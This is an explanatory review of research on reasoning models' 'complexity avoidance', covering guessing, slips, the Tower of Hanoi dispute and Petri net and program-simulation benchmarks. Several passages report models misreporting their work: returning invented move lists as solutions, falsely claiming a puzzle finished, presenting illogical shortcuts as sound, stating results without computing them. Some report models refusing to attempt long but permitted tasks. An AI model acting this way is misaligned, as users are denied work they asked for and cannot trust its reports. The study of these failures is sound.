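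Malek and colleagues describe such answers as plans with hallucinated parameters. A wrong total could also be an ordinary addition error. Checking many wrong totals would help distinguish the two, because addition errors should produce totals above the budget as well as below it, but the study does not report how many fell on each side.

### Slips, copying errors and remembered answers

Many of the failures in this study were unrelated to shortcuts. One response stated the rule for negating "there is no x such that…" and broke it in the next line. Copying errors were common in logic problems where each statement had a random 20-letter name, because models abbreviated the names to single letters and mixed them up. Formulas that repeated the same eight statements many times also caused confusion.

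Errors in word counting seem to be mostly slips. The model had to count how often each of one, three or six words appeared in a paragraph, again with five attempts. o1 scored at least 0.95 on paragraphs of up to 400 words, but fell below 0.40 when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs of at least 2,000 words. On paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with one word, 0.55 with three and 0.35 with six. Malek and colleagues think the difficulty is keeping several counts at once. Six separate counts with a 0.90 chance each would all succeed 53% of the time, so counting several words at once may make each count less reliable, though 20 problems are too few to be sure.

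Counting letters in the same paragraphs was much harder for most models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05 at best, and o3 fell from 0.80 to 0.45 as the paragraphs got longer, while o1 was always right. Malek and colleagues blame tokenization.

The study's arithmetic word problems produced both slips and guesses. They describe people who own, give away and share out fruit and vegetables, with irrelevant people and sentences mixed in. In one problem, o1 left out the two blueberries a man already had when he received 38 more, and answered 23 instead of 25. In another, it narrowed Gregorio's onions down to either 21 or 35. An irrelevant sentence gave his age as 35, and o1 wrote that this was "very likely a hint that he ends up with 35 onions!" and answered 35.

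Models can also give a remembered answer instead of checking. Malek and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one, the task is to count the ducks when two are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left. The answer is five, but o1 gave the original riddle's answer of three and explained that "Chicken" was one duck's nickname. o1 solved 86.7% of the original puzzles and 59.8% of the trivial ones, while o3 solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the trivial ones. Like the counting errors caused by distractors, these errors are closer to the reverse of complexity avoidance.

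The study doesn't count these kinds of failure, so the share of wrong answers that were guesses is unknown. Its clearest examples of guessing on logic and travel problems come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, none of which was working as a reasoning model. For o1, the appendix shows mainly slips and misreadings, along with the onion example. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning trace, so these examples come from its visible answers.

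### Correct answers with a missing argument

Accuracy scores do not distinguish lucky guesses from correct reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for such guesses in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They define an "unfaithful illogical shortcut" as a clearly illogical step that the model takes towards the answer and presents as sound.

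The researchers used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess, which excludes yes-or-no questions, and kept only the correct responses. A language model picked out the steps each answer depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning on, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of those steps, such as whether it made an obviously invalid deduction. If all eight answers fitted the definition, the researchers reviewed the response by hand.

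One problem is to find the whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which makes the left side 14, and 14 is not four times a square. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for n = 2 or above. This conclusion is correct, but the model had tested only that one pair of values.

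The missing proof is short. If n is 3 or more, the equation forces a, b and c to be even, and if n = 2, it forces them to be multiples of 3. Dividing them by 2 or 3 gives a smaller solution, to which the same argument applies, and positive whole numbers cannot keep shrinking forever. This may not be complexity avoidance in the strict sense, because Claude did not drop a long method and nothing in the response suggests that it had found any method.

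The test covered three pairs of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, each with one reasoning model and one ordinary model. The reasoning models took fewer such shortcuts in all three pairs, with an overall gap of 17.1 percentage points. With a newer model as judge, the gap was 18.7 points. When the researchers generated new answers to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one again, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Some problems therefore lead to shortcuts more often than others. Memorised answers don't fully explain the shortcuts, because shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, held after the models' training data ended. Manual review confirmed 14 of the 17 cases flagged on that exam.

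DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also classed steps from their own answers as clearly illogical when asked about those steps separately. They could recognise the gap in logic, at least when the question pointed to it.

The rates apply only to correct answers, whereas *OMEGA* analyzed wrong ones. This may widen the gap between the pairs, because a weaker model probably gets more of its correct answers by luck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 69 problems without extended reasoning and 114 with it. Arcuschin and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound. A later section discusses why training might reward guesses of this kind.

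### Later results

All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of any of the tests on the leading models of late 2026. Newer work on related tasks has produced mixed results.

*Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (2025) found something close to complexity avoidance when models analyzed how the classes in a program (its building blocks) depend on one another. When models had guidance or only had to verify a claim, their traces typically covered more than 85% of the classes. On open-ended questions, coverage fell below 50% as the number of classes grew, and responses got shorter on the most complex cases. The study calls this "cognitive shortcutting" and suggests that the models began comparing the classes one by one, which soon became too long to finish.

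Models can also fail to use valid shortcuts. *SenseMath* (2026) tested them on arithmetic problems that have one, such as 98 × 50, which can be solved as 5,000 − 100. When told to work step by step, models used the shortcut in only 20 to 39% of their answers with four-digit numbers and 37 to 59% with sixteen-digit numbers. A prompt that encouraged number sense raised the four-digit figure to between 68 and 86%. Models seem to take shortcuts more often when calculations are longer, whether or not the shortcuts are valid.

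Reasoning models can stay accurate on some long chains of logic. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on chains of equivalences, where A matches B and B matches C, so A matches C. At the largest problem size, 144, Gemini 3 Flash, which the study classes as a non-reasoning model, had a peak error rate of about 22%. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 stayed below 1%, although its errors rose slightly as the chains got longer.

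## Listing the moves of the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about complexity avoidance concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution is simple but gets very long as disks are added. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models stopped solving it at around eight disks, and wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles than on medium-sized ones. Critics replied that the models could solve the puzzle but had cut their answers short.

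### The puzzle and its solution

The puzzle has three pegs (A, B and C) and N disks of different sizes, which start on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to peg C, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move N disks from A to C, move the top N − 1 disks to B, move the largest disk to C, and then move the N − 1 disks from B to C. With three disks, this takes seven moves:

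- Move the top two disks to B: disk 1 (the smallest) from A to C, disk 2 from A to B, disk 1 from C to B.
- Move the largest disk: disk 3 from A to C.
- Move the two disks to C: disk 1 from B to A, disk 2 from B to C, disk 1 from A to C.

If M(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then M(1) = 1 and M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, which gives

M(N) = 2^N − 1

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

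Finding each move requires no search. Raju and Netrapalli give models a rule that identifies the disk from the move number. The disk's number is the position, counting from the right, of the rightmost 1 in the move number's binary form. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so disk 3 moves. Each disk also travels around the pegs in a fixed direction, which determines where it goes. A large puzzle is difficult only because the list is long and the solver has to keep track of the disks.

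### The Apple study

The Apple researchers used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, all of which they could enlarge without changing the rules. In Checker Jumping, two rows of N checkers swap places in (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World requires rearranging two stacks of blocks into one.

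The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They analysed 25 responses per model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and no model had a code interpreter.

A model had to return the complete list of moves in a fixed format. A simulator then played the moves one by one, and a response was correct only if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place. The list did not have to be the shortest possible.

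On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. In one trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a two-disk puzzle in three moves and then repeated the same solution six times, partly because it thought the description of the goal was garbled. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon dropped to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% with eight disks and collapsed at nine. (With 25 responses, every score would be a multiple of 4%, so this one must come from a different number, perhaps because the researchers discarded responses in the wrong format.)

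The models used more reasoning tokens as problem size increased, but began to use fewer near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though most responses were well below the length limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Illusion of Thinking* interprets the drop as a sign of a limit on how far reasoning can scale. A follow-up study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish.

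Token counts alone are not enough to tell which of these readings is right. Token use doesn't always drop on hard problems. In Dai and Fan's counting experiments, it jumped just past the length at which models lost count. The traces could help, but OpenAI hides them for o3-mini, which had the largest drop. A later section covers proposed laws for how reasoning effort should grow.

### Supplying the algorithm

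In another test, the Apple researchers put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers had expected following an algorithm to take much less work than finding one, and concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps.

Lawrence Chan gave a simpler explanation in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), a critique he posted within days of the study. He argued that the models had already learned the algorithm, so putting it in the prompt added no new information, and that the hard part is carrying it out by hand for hundreds of steps.

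The Apple researchers answered this objection by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar to the models, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search that tries every possible move and goes back when it reaches a dead end. It therefore doesn't specify which move to make, and following it by hand can take many more steps than the solution contains. Only the Tower of Hanoi version tests whether models can execute a known sequence of steps, and Chan and the Apple researchers largely agree that models struggle to do this.

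### How many tokens the list needs

In the best-known comment on the study, Alex Lawsen estimates that a move such as "[1, 0, 2]," takes about ten tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) estimate about eight in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. The table uses ten. Its last column assumes 40 extra tokens per move for a more careful method, in which the model also writes out the contents of all three pegs after each move.

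| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 tokens | Tokens for the list and pegs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 12,750 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 51,150 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 204,750 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | 1,638,350 |

With fifteen disks, no correct answer would fit within the token limit, so we can't learn anything about the model from a failure. With twelve, the list fits only if the model writes it once, but the prompt required the full list whenever a model explored a solution in its reasoning. With eight or ten, even the careful method fits.

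The token limit cannot explain why the models collapsed at seven to nine disks. Khan and colleagues calculate that the list of moves exceeds the limit at about thirteen disks. They say this matches the reported failures, but on the Tower of Hanoi the models failed with far fewer disks. The Apple researchers made the same point in their reply to critics and removed all puzzles with more than twelve disks from the revised study.

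### The published comment

Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, intended his comment partly as a joke, and Claude Opus did most of the writing. The first version listed the model as an author, "C. Opus", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025). The preprint server's rules do not allow listing an AI model as an author, so the current version names only Lawsen.

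Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as saying he had intended the comment as obvious satire. Lawsen wrote that he realised he'd "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality.

Lawsen's comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), still contained serious objections. He argues that models cut the list short on purpose, citing a Twitter user who reran the puzzle and got an answer that ended with "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". He points out that automatic scoring treats such an answer as a failure to solve the puzzle.

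The Apple study's scoring program would probably not have distinguished a deliberately shortened answer from a failed one, because it deleted comments (text after a # sign) before checking a list of moves. If a model wrote a hundred correct moves and then "# the pattern continues", the program would delete the note and mark the moves as a wrong solution.

Lawsen's first version also claimed that the models had run out of tokens. It assumed that a model had to rewrite the complete list of moves at every step of its reasoning, which would take about 5 × (2^N)² tokens and use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers objected that models write the list only once for large puzzles. In the corrected version, the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of moves, and the limit is at twelve or thirteen disks. Lawsen also corrected the number of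 tokens per move, which had been five in the text but ten in the formula.

Before these corrections, the argument concluded that models cannot write more tokens than they have room for. The corrected version concludes that they have "some awareness of their own context limits", and Lawsen now says that they may misjudge how much room they have and stop too early. This would be complexity avoidance, but a few quoted words from someone else's rerun are weak evidence of how often it happened.

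Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. He reports very high accuracy with under 5,000 tokens per answer, but gives no exact scores and says he ran too few trials for a reliable result.

Asking for a program changes the task, because a model can write one without tracking any disks. The recursive solution takes only a few lines of code and is a standard textbook example. A correct program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it could carry out 255 moves by hand. The Apple researchers compare the change to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair for an experiment about manual computation, but not for a user who only needs the moves. The section after next discusses what models gain from running code.

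Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple researchers scored the models as having failed. They removed these sizes and replied that their main finding still holds, because models mostly failed even with three pairs, where the solution takes eleven moves.

Lawsen adds that the models lost marks for correctly recognising an impossible puzzle, but he gives no examples. Even if a model had called the puzzle impossible, it might not have worked this out, since Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, without tools, sometimes called solvable versions "logically impossible" too.

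### Chan's rerun

Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi experiment and read the responses. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing the moves by hand would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm, then returned an incorrect list in the required format without working out the moves. Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's chatbot app, regularly refused to try.

Solving nine disks takes 511 moves, or about 5,110 tokens, so a complete list fits easily within the study's limit. If a model returns an invented list instead, that is complexity avoidance, and it also explains why reasoning tokens would fall on large puzzles.

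Chan sees the drop in tokens as a sign of good judgement, because carrying out hundreds of steps by hand is error-prone. He says he would write a script himself, and that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. This is a good defence of stopping, but not of returning an invented list. An honest response would have given the algorithm and said the list was missing or incomplete.

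### Errors in the list

A small error rate can also make accuracy collapse, because each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. If DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% accuracy with eight disks came only from independent errors, the compounding formula gives an error rate of about 0.67% per move. At that rate, accuracy would be 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

The positions of the errors only partly fit this explanation. In their reply to critics, the Apple researchers say the first wrong move typically comes within the first 100 or so moves with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 with eight. An error rate of 0.67% per move would put the first error before move 104 in half of all long attempts, which is roughly right for ten disks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate doesn't explain why it failed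 earlier on the larger puzzle. We would expect earlier errors if it stopped working out the moves on larger puzzles, as in Chan's rerun.

The simulator recorded the position and type of each first failure, but the researchers report only the positions. A count of the types would show how many lists contained an illegal move and how many were legal but ended too early.

Another experiment tested whether randomness causes the collapse. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, but at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the most likely one. At that setting, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness was not the cause. This does not rule out compounding errors, because the most likely token can be wrong. A model also gives nearly the same response every time at temperature zero, so the test amounts to little more than one independent attempt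 per number of disks.

A single response can contain both an error and a false claim to have finished. *BeyondBench* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, prints an answer that Qwen3-4B gave, with extended reasoning off, to a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves. At move 23, the model illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3. (In the shortest solution, disk 1 moves on every odd-numbered move, so it should have moved here.) The model continued to entry 63, where it wrote that all the disks were on peg C. A six-disk puzzle takes 63 moves, so the model may have followed the pattern of a smaller puzzle.

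### Counting how often models give up

Resolving the dispute over the Apple study required counting how many failures occurred because models gave up. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) provides this count. The researchers gave six models puzzles of up to twelve disks, with 30 problems at each size, and analysed 1,585 responses. Several language models judged whether each response described the task as too long or beyond the model's capacity. The researchers then separated failures where a model abandoned the task for one of these reasons from failures where it tried and got the answer wrong.

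| Model | Failures where the model gave up (%) | Failures where it tried and was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | 94.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which were also in the Apple study, gave up most often and abandoned nearly all of the hardest puzzles. The critics therefore seem to be right about much of what happened with these two models, but their explanation accounts for only a small share of the failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

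The count depends on what models write, so a model that gives up without saying so is misclassified. This may matter most for o4-mini, because OpenAI hides its trace. A model that gives up also might not have been able to finish. At its estimated error rate, DeepSeek-R1 would complete a ten-disk list about once in a thousand attempts.

Igbinedion and colleagues call the behaviour "context anxiety" and attribute it partly to poor estimates of length. After each response, they asked the model to estimate how many tokens the solution had required, then divided that estimate by the number it had used. Models that had expressed worry about length overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%.

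An error of 24% seems too small to explain why the models give up. A ten-disk list takes about 10,230 tokens, and a model that overestimates by 24% would expect about 12,700, only a fifth of the 64,000-token limit. The models may also have misjudged their limit, or they may stop for reasons unrelated to it, such as a habit from training.

Responses that expressed worry about length were not always shorter. Wrong answers with such statements used more tokens on average than wrong answers without them, possibly because such statements were more common on large puzzles. Some models expressed worry but still solved the puzzle. After the researchers adjusted for the model and the number of disks, these correct solutions took 54% more tokens than correct solutions without such statements. The falling token counts in the Apple study may therefore have more than one cause.

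Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour away. They collected solutions from several models, kept only the correct ones that expressed no concern about length, and trained a model on them. This cut the behaviour by more than half, so at least some of the giving up was a habit that training could change. Accuracy also improved more than it did after training on all correct solutions, so the choice of solutions mattered, not just the extra practice.

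In the Apple study, a model scores zero whether it is unable to list the moves or decides not to write such a long list, so the accuracy scores can't show which happened. Together with the later work, they suggest that models failed for both reasons, in proportions that vary by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often stopped when they had plenty of room to continue, and when they did attempt long lists, they were probably too unreliable to finish them.

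### Tests on newer models

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. The newest models were Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy followed the same general pattern. It was high on small problems and dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a certain size. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

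They argue that a model that really understands the algorithm should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But for the Tower of Hanoi, their own formula gives the chance of success with N disks as p^(2^N − 1), where p is the chance of getting one move right. This drops abruptly as disks are added, even if the model follows the algorithm throughout. A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against the number of moves.

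Raju and Netrapalli reduce the problem of length by asking for only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle. At ten tokens per move, the list takes about 300 tokens, so a model has little reason to abbreviate it and an error is more likely to be a mistake in working out the moves. They also describe the binary rule in the prompt and shuffle the disks' labels so that a memorised list won't work. Asking for 30, 100 and 300 moves of the same puzzle would show whether models start to give up as the list grows.

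No published rerun seems to include the leading models of late 2026, but evidence from a different task suggests that ten disks may no longer be a serious obstacle. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with 80% accuracy, which implies an error rate of about 0.01% per step. If it listed moves as reliably, it would solve about 90% of ten-disk puzzles and 66% of twelve-disk ones, provided it wrote out every move.

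## Simulating Petri nets and program runs

A model familiar with the Tower of Hanoi can describe the pattern of the remaining moves instead of working them out. For a randomly generated Petri net or an unfamiliar program, it usually has to work out each state from the previous one. Researchers have classified models' errors on both kinds of task. On short programs, models took wrong steps far more often than they skipped steps. The results for Petri nets are more mixed, because many of the questions require search as well as simulation.

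### Four firings of a small net

A Petri net is a diagram that engineers use to model systems where several things happen at once, such as communication protocols and production lines. It has places, which hold counters like those in a board game, and transitions, which remove counters from some places and add counters to others. The counters are usually called "tokens", but below, "token" always means a unit of text that a model reads or writes.

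Let M(p) be the number of counters in place p. A transition t takes W(p, t) counters from p and puts W(t, p) there. It can fire only if M(p) ≥ W(p, t) for every place, and afterwards each place holds

M′(p) = M(p) − W(p, t) + W(t, p)

Take a net with places A, B and C and three transitions:

- t1 takes one counter from A and puts one in B.
- t2 takes two counters from B and puts one in C.
- t3 takes one counter from A and one from C, and puts one in B.

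The net starts with three counters in A. The last column of the table shows what happens if a model does not remove a counter from A at the second firing.

| Firing | Correct state (A, B, C) | State after one missed update |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| t1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| t1 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| t2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| t3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The model makes no other mistake, but every later state it records has one counter too many in A. After the fourth firing, no transition in the real net has the counters it needs, but t1 can still fire in the model's record. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) found that early errors spread in the same way when models simulated finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed set of states.

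### Questions about larger nets

*PetriBench*, a benchmark by Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), has 4,800 questions at three difficulty levels, each about a different generated net. Its six tasks fall into four families, according to whether a question is about one part of the net or all of it, and whether it covers a limited number of firings or an unlimited one. The table gives the answers for the small net above, along with the best and median scores on hard nets among 36 model configurations. (A model tested at three reasoning settings counts as three configurations.)

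| Family | Question | Answer for the small net | Best (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part, limited | Fewest firings to put enough counters in a given place | 3, for one counter in C | 76.8 | 5.6 |
| Whole, limited | Number of different states within three firings | 5 | 86.2 | 6.3 |
| Part, unlimited | Is a given transition unable ever to fire? | No, for t3 | 91.0 | 50.5 |
| Part, unlimited | Can a given transition always fire again later, whatever happens? | No, for t3 | 93.5 | 53.5 |
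| Whole, unlimited | Can the net get stuck? | Yes | 92.0 | 51.8 |
| Whole, unlimited | Does the number of counters stay within some limit? | Yes | 69.0 | 50.0 |

The nets are much larger than the example. Hard nets in the state-counting task average 51 places and 60 transitions, and those in the task about transitions that can never fire average 246 places and 622 transitions. In the fewest-firings task, the correct answer is between 20 and 50 on easy nets and between 140 and 170 on hard ones.

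Models had one attempt at each question and no external tools, and most could write up to 128,000 tokens.

Guessing would score about 25% overall, because half of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort did best on easy nets, with 96.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting did best on hard nets, with 77.8%. The median configuration fell from 62.7% on easy nets to 40.4% on medium ones and 29.7% on hard ones, which is barely better than guessing.

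Some models may have given the same answer to every hard question about whether the counters stay within a limit. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored exactly 50.0% at all three effort settings. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the 200 questions, and random guessing would score exactly 50.0% only about 6% of the time, so six such scores are very unlikely to be chance. Most configurations did better on nets without a limit, which suggests that the repeated answer was "no". The models seem more likely to have defaulted to this answer than to have reached it through mistakes in simulating the nets. Missing a removal can make a net seem to gain counters forever, but such mistakes probably wouldn't produce the wrong answer on all hundred nets that do have a limit. It isn't possible to tell from the scores how much work the models did before answering.

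### More and less reasoning

Extra reasoning effort helped some models far more than others. On hard nets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium effort, 59.8% at high and 77.8% at extra high, while Grok 4.6 rose only from 52.6% to 56.5% over the same settings.

On individual tasks, more effort sometimes lowered the score. Claude Opus 5 counted states correctly on 82.0% of hard nets at high effort and 72.2% at extra high. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 36.8% to 7.8% on the hard fewest-firings questions when effort rose from medium to high. It may have run out of tokens, since its output limit of 65,536 was about half that of most other models.

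Koussios and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's internal reasoning on a quarter of the questions. Accuracy fell from 54.3% at medium effort to 25.7%, although the researchers still asked for an explanation and the model sometimes wrote more visible text than it had used for reasoning. In that text, it often stated the number of states or the net's behaviour without working it out. The researchers describe this as a recurring failure but don't report how often it occurred. It is the benchmark's clearest sign of complexity avoidance and resembles GPT-5.2's refusal to count digits in its visible answers.

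### The first error in 2,960 traces

For each configuration, the researchers sampled up to three wrong answers for each combination of task, difficulty level and, where applicable, correct answer (yes or no). This gave 2,960 failed traces. GPT-5.6 Sol agents, with access to a program that analyses Petri nets, described the first error in each trace. Another GPT-5.6 Sol agent grouped the descriptions into detailed types, and a person merged the types into five families. A fresh agent then assigned each trace to one family, or to none if there was too little evidence.

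*PetriBench* does not sort the families into slips and avoidance, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Family | What goes wrong | Closest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Transition semantics | The model misreads a connection, fires a transition that cannot fire, or records the wrong counters | Slip in manual computation |
| Solution aggregation | It miscounts, counts a state twice or picks the wrong minimum | Slip in manual computation |
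| Answer emission | It reaches the right conclusion but reports a different one | Slip in manual computation |
| Behavior search | It follows the rules correctly but overlooks a part of the net that decides the answer | Either |
| Property inference | It draws a conclusion about the net that its findings don't support | Often complexity avoidance |

The text of *PetriBench* describes how common each family of errors is only in general terms, without percentages. Errors in transition semantics dominate the fewest-firings task, where the model must follow a long sequence of states. Aggregation errors make up a much larger share of the errors in the state-counting task.

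For example, suppose ten transitions can always fire and their order doesn't affect the result. There are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 sequences of up to three firings, but they lead to only 286 different states. A model that lists the sequences has to recognise hundreds of duplicates.

As effort increased, the number of transition errors stayed fairly stable while search, inference and aggregation errors became less common. Koussios and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning improves the search more than the bookkeeping. The sample is weak evidence for this because it could include at most 90 traces per configuration and averaged 82, so the total had little room to fall. The three error families shrank either because the high-effort runs had fewer failures to sample or because more of their traces ended up in other groups, possibly including those that the agent couldn't classify.

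The labels are also uncertain because nobody checked all of them by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models tested. Reassuringly, the agent never assigned property inference to the two tasks with a limited number of firings, where that error shouldn't occur. But each trace is labeled only for its first error, so if a model misreads a connection and later guesses, the guess isn't counted.

The direction of the wrong answers is evidence independent of the agent's labels. In the fewest-firings task, models consistently answered too low. No legal sequence can be shorter than the minimum, so a low answer means that the model broke a rule, lost track of the counters or estimated the number without following a sequence. A model that stopped searching too soon would have missed the shortest sequence and answered too high. Models also tended to report too few states, probably because they missed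 some.

### Predicting what a program returns

A program run is simpler to simulate, because a given input normally allows only one path. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict the output of 427 short Python programs. The programs came from two collections of programming tasks, with 164 from HumanEval+ (averaging 8 lines) and 263 from the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench (averaging 12 lines).

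Each program had twelve inputs. Five were ordinary, five were edge cases (such as an empty list or the largest allowed number), and two were invalid and made the program fail. The model had to recognise the failure. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which the study sometimes calls GPT-4o.

Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, collection and type of input. Pooled over all four models, it was 94% on ordinary inputs, 89% on edge cases and 91% on invalid inputs. Three of the researchers independently labelled the 1,400 failures on ordinary and edge-case inputs, and three others reviewed the labels. The table breaks down these failures.

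| Category | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | 48% | Counts 50 a's and 50 b's as 96 items |
| Indexing | 127 | 9% | Runs a loop that should never start |
| Misreported output | 116 | 8% | Finds "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | 8% | Leaves out updates inside a loop |
| Missing check or faulty logic | 99 | 7% | Treats 2,639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
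| Misread input | 97 | 7% | Gets the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | 6% | Judges a false condition to be true |
| Built-in functions | 55 | 4% | Gets the result of a hash function wrong |
| Hallucination | 34 | 2% | Makes up large numbers instead of calculating them |

One computation error occurred when Gemini had to produce a list in which each even-numbered term i is 1 + i/2, and each odd-numbered term from the third onwards is the sum of the two terms before it and the one after it. Term 3 should be 2 + 3 + (1 + 4/2) = 8, but Gemini got 9. The next odd term uses that result, so the error carries forward, as the table shows for a run with no further mistakes.

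| Term | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 15 | 4 | 24 |
| After the slip | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 16 | 4 | 25 |

The even terms stay correct because they depend only on their position. In the small Petri net, the extra counter stayed in A for the rest of the run, so every later state was wrong.

A hallucination by Claude looks much more like complexity avoidance. The program returns a list in which each even term i is the factorial of i (the product of all whole numbers up to i). Claude calculated these correctly up to term 28, which has 30 digits, and then made up large numbers for the rest. In another case, Gemini assumed that a slow program would exceed a time limit, when it would have finished and returned an answer.

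The models failed more often on programs with fewer branches. Measures of code complexity, such as the number of branches, describe the text of a program, not how many steps it takes to run. A three-line loop can repeat a thousand times, and edge cases often use the largest input a program allows.

### Correcting a step with a tool

Abdollahi and colleagues tested whether a tool could repair the computation errors. For 439 errors, they found the step where the model went wrong, then wrote and ran short Python code for that calculation. They gave the model the correct part of its trace and the correct result of the calculation, and asked it to finish. The number of errors fell from 439 to 181.

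A correct number wasn't always enough, and 181 errors remained. Some models failed to work the result into their reasoning, some had also misjudged a loop or a branch, and some made new mistakes. Some of the improvement may not have come from the calculation, because the researchers had also located the error and discarded everything after it. They don't report a comparison with simply letting the model try again from the same point. The test also doesn't show whether a model would have used the tool correctly by itself, since the model neither chose the calculation nor wrote the code.

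### Wrong steps and skipped steps

In the program study, wrong steps outnumber skipped ones. Skipped statements make up 8% of the failures, or 18% when all missing checks and hallucinations are included. Even 18% probably overstates complexity avoidance, because a model can leave out a line by accident. The balance also varies by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 accounting for 60 of the 113 skipped statements and o4-mini for only eight.

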